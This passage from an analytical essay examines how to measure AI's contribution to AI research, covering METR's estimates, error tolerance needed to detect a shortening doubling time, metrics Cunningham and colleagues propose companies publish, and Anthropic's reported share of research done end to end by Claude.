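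According to Rodriguez, METR could not rule out much faster progress at Anthropic within six months. That is a reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't establish a trend.

A convincing series of estimates would use one method throughout. A constant percentage error would then not matter, since a method that always gave double the true contribution would still give the right doubling time. Random errors, however, could hide a change in the doubling time. If it shortened from 12 months to 6 over two years, quarterly measurements would need random errors of about 10 per cent or less to have an even chance of distinguishing this from a constant doubling time at the 95 per cent confidence level. With monthly measurements, the errors could be about 15 per cent. METR's current range for AI's contribution at Anthropic, from 0.23 to 1.14, spans a factor of five.

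The series also has to span several generations of models, so that one unusually good model does not determine the trend. The most direct method would be to compare teams with and without AI tools in every generation, but few companies would be willing to make a team work without AI for long. They could instead compare each new model with the previous one and multiply the gains together, although errors would accumulate with each generation.

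Cunningham and colleagues suggest figures that companies could publish without running trials. The most useful would be the growth of algorithmic efficiency, how research spending is divided among staff, data and different uses of compute, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. Outsiders have only uncertain estimates of the compute used to train models since 2024, and no figures for the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues argue that it may be most important to measure how strongly better AI speeds up research, and to estimate when that feedback will be strong enough to sustain itself.

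Anthropic has one series of roughly this kind. Rodriguez reports that Claude did almost none of the company's research work end to end in early 2026 but about a quarter by August, under human supervision. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. The implied doubling time depends heavily on what "almost none" means. A rise from 1 per cent to 25 per cent is 4.6 doublings, but a rise from 5 per cent is only 2.3. The share can also double only twice more before it reaches 100 per cent, so its growth will have to slow even if AI's contribution to the pace of research keeps accelerating.
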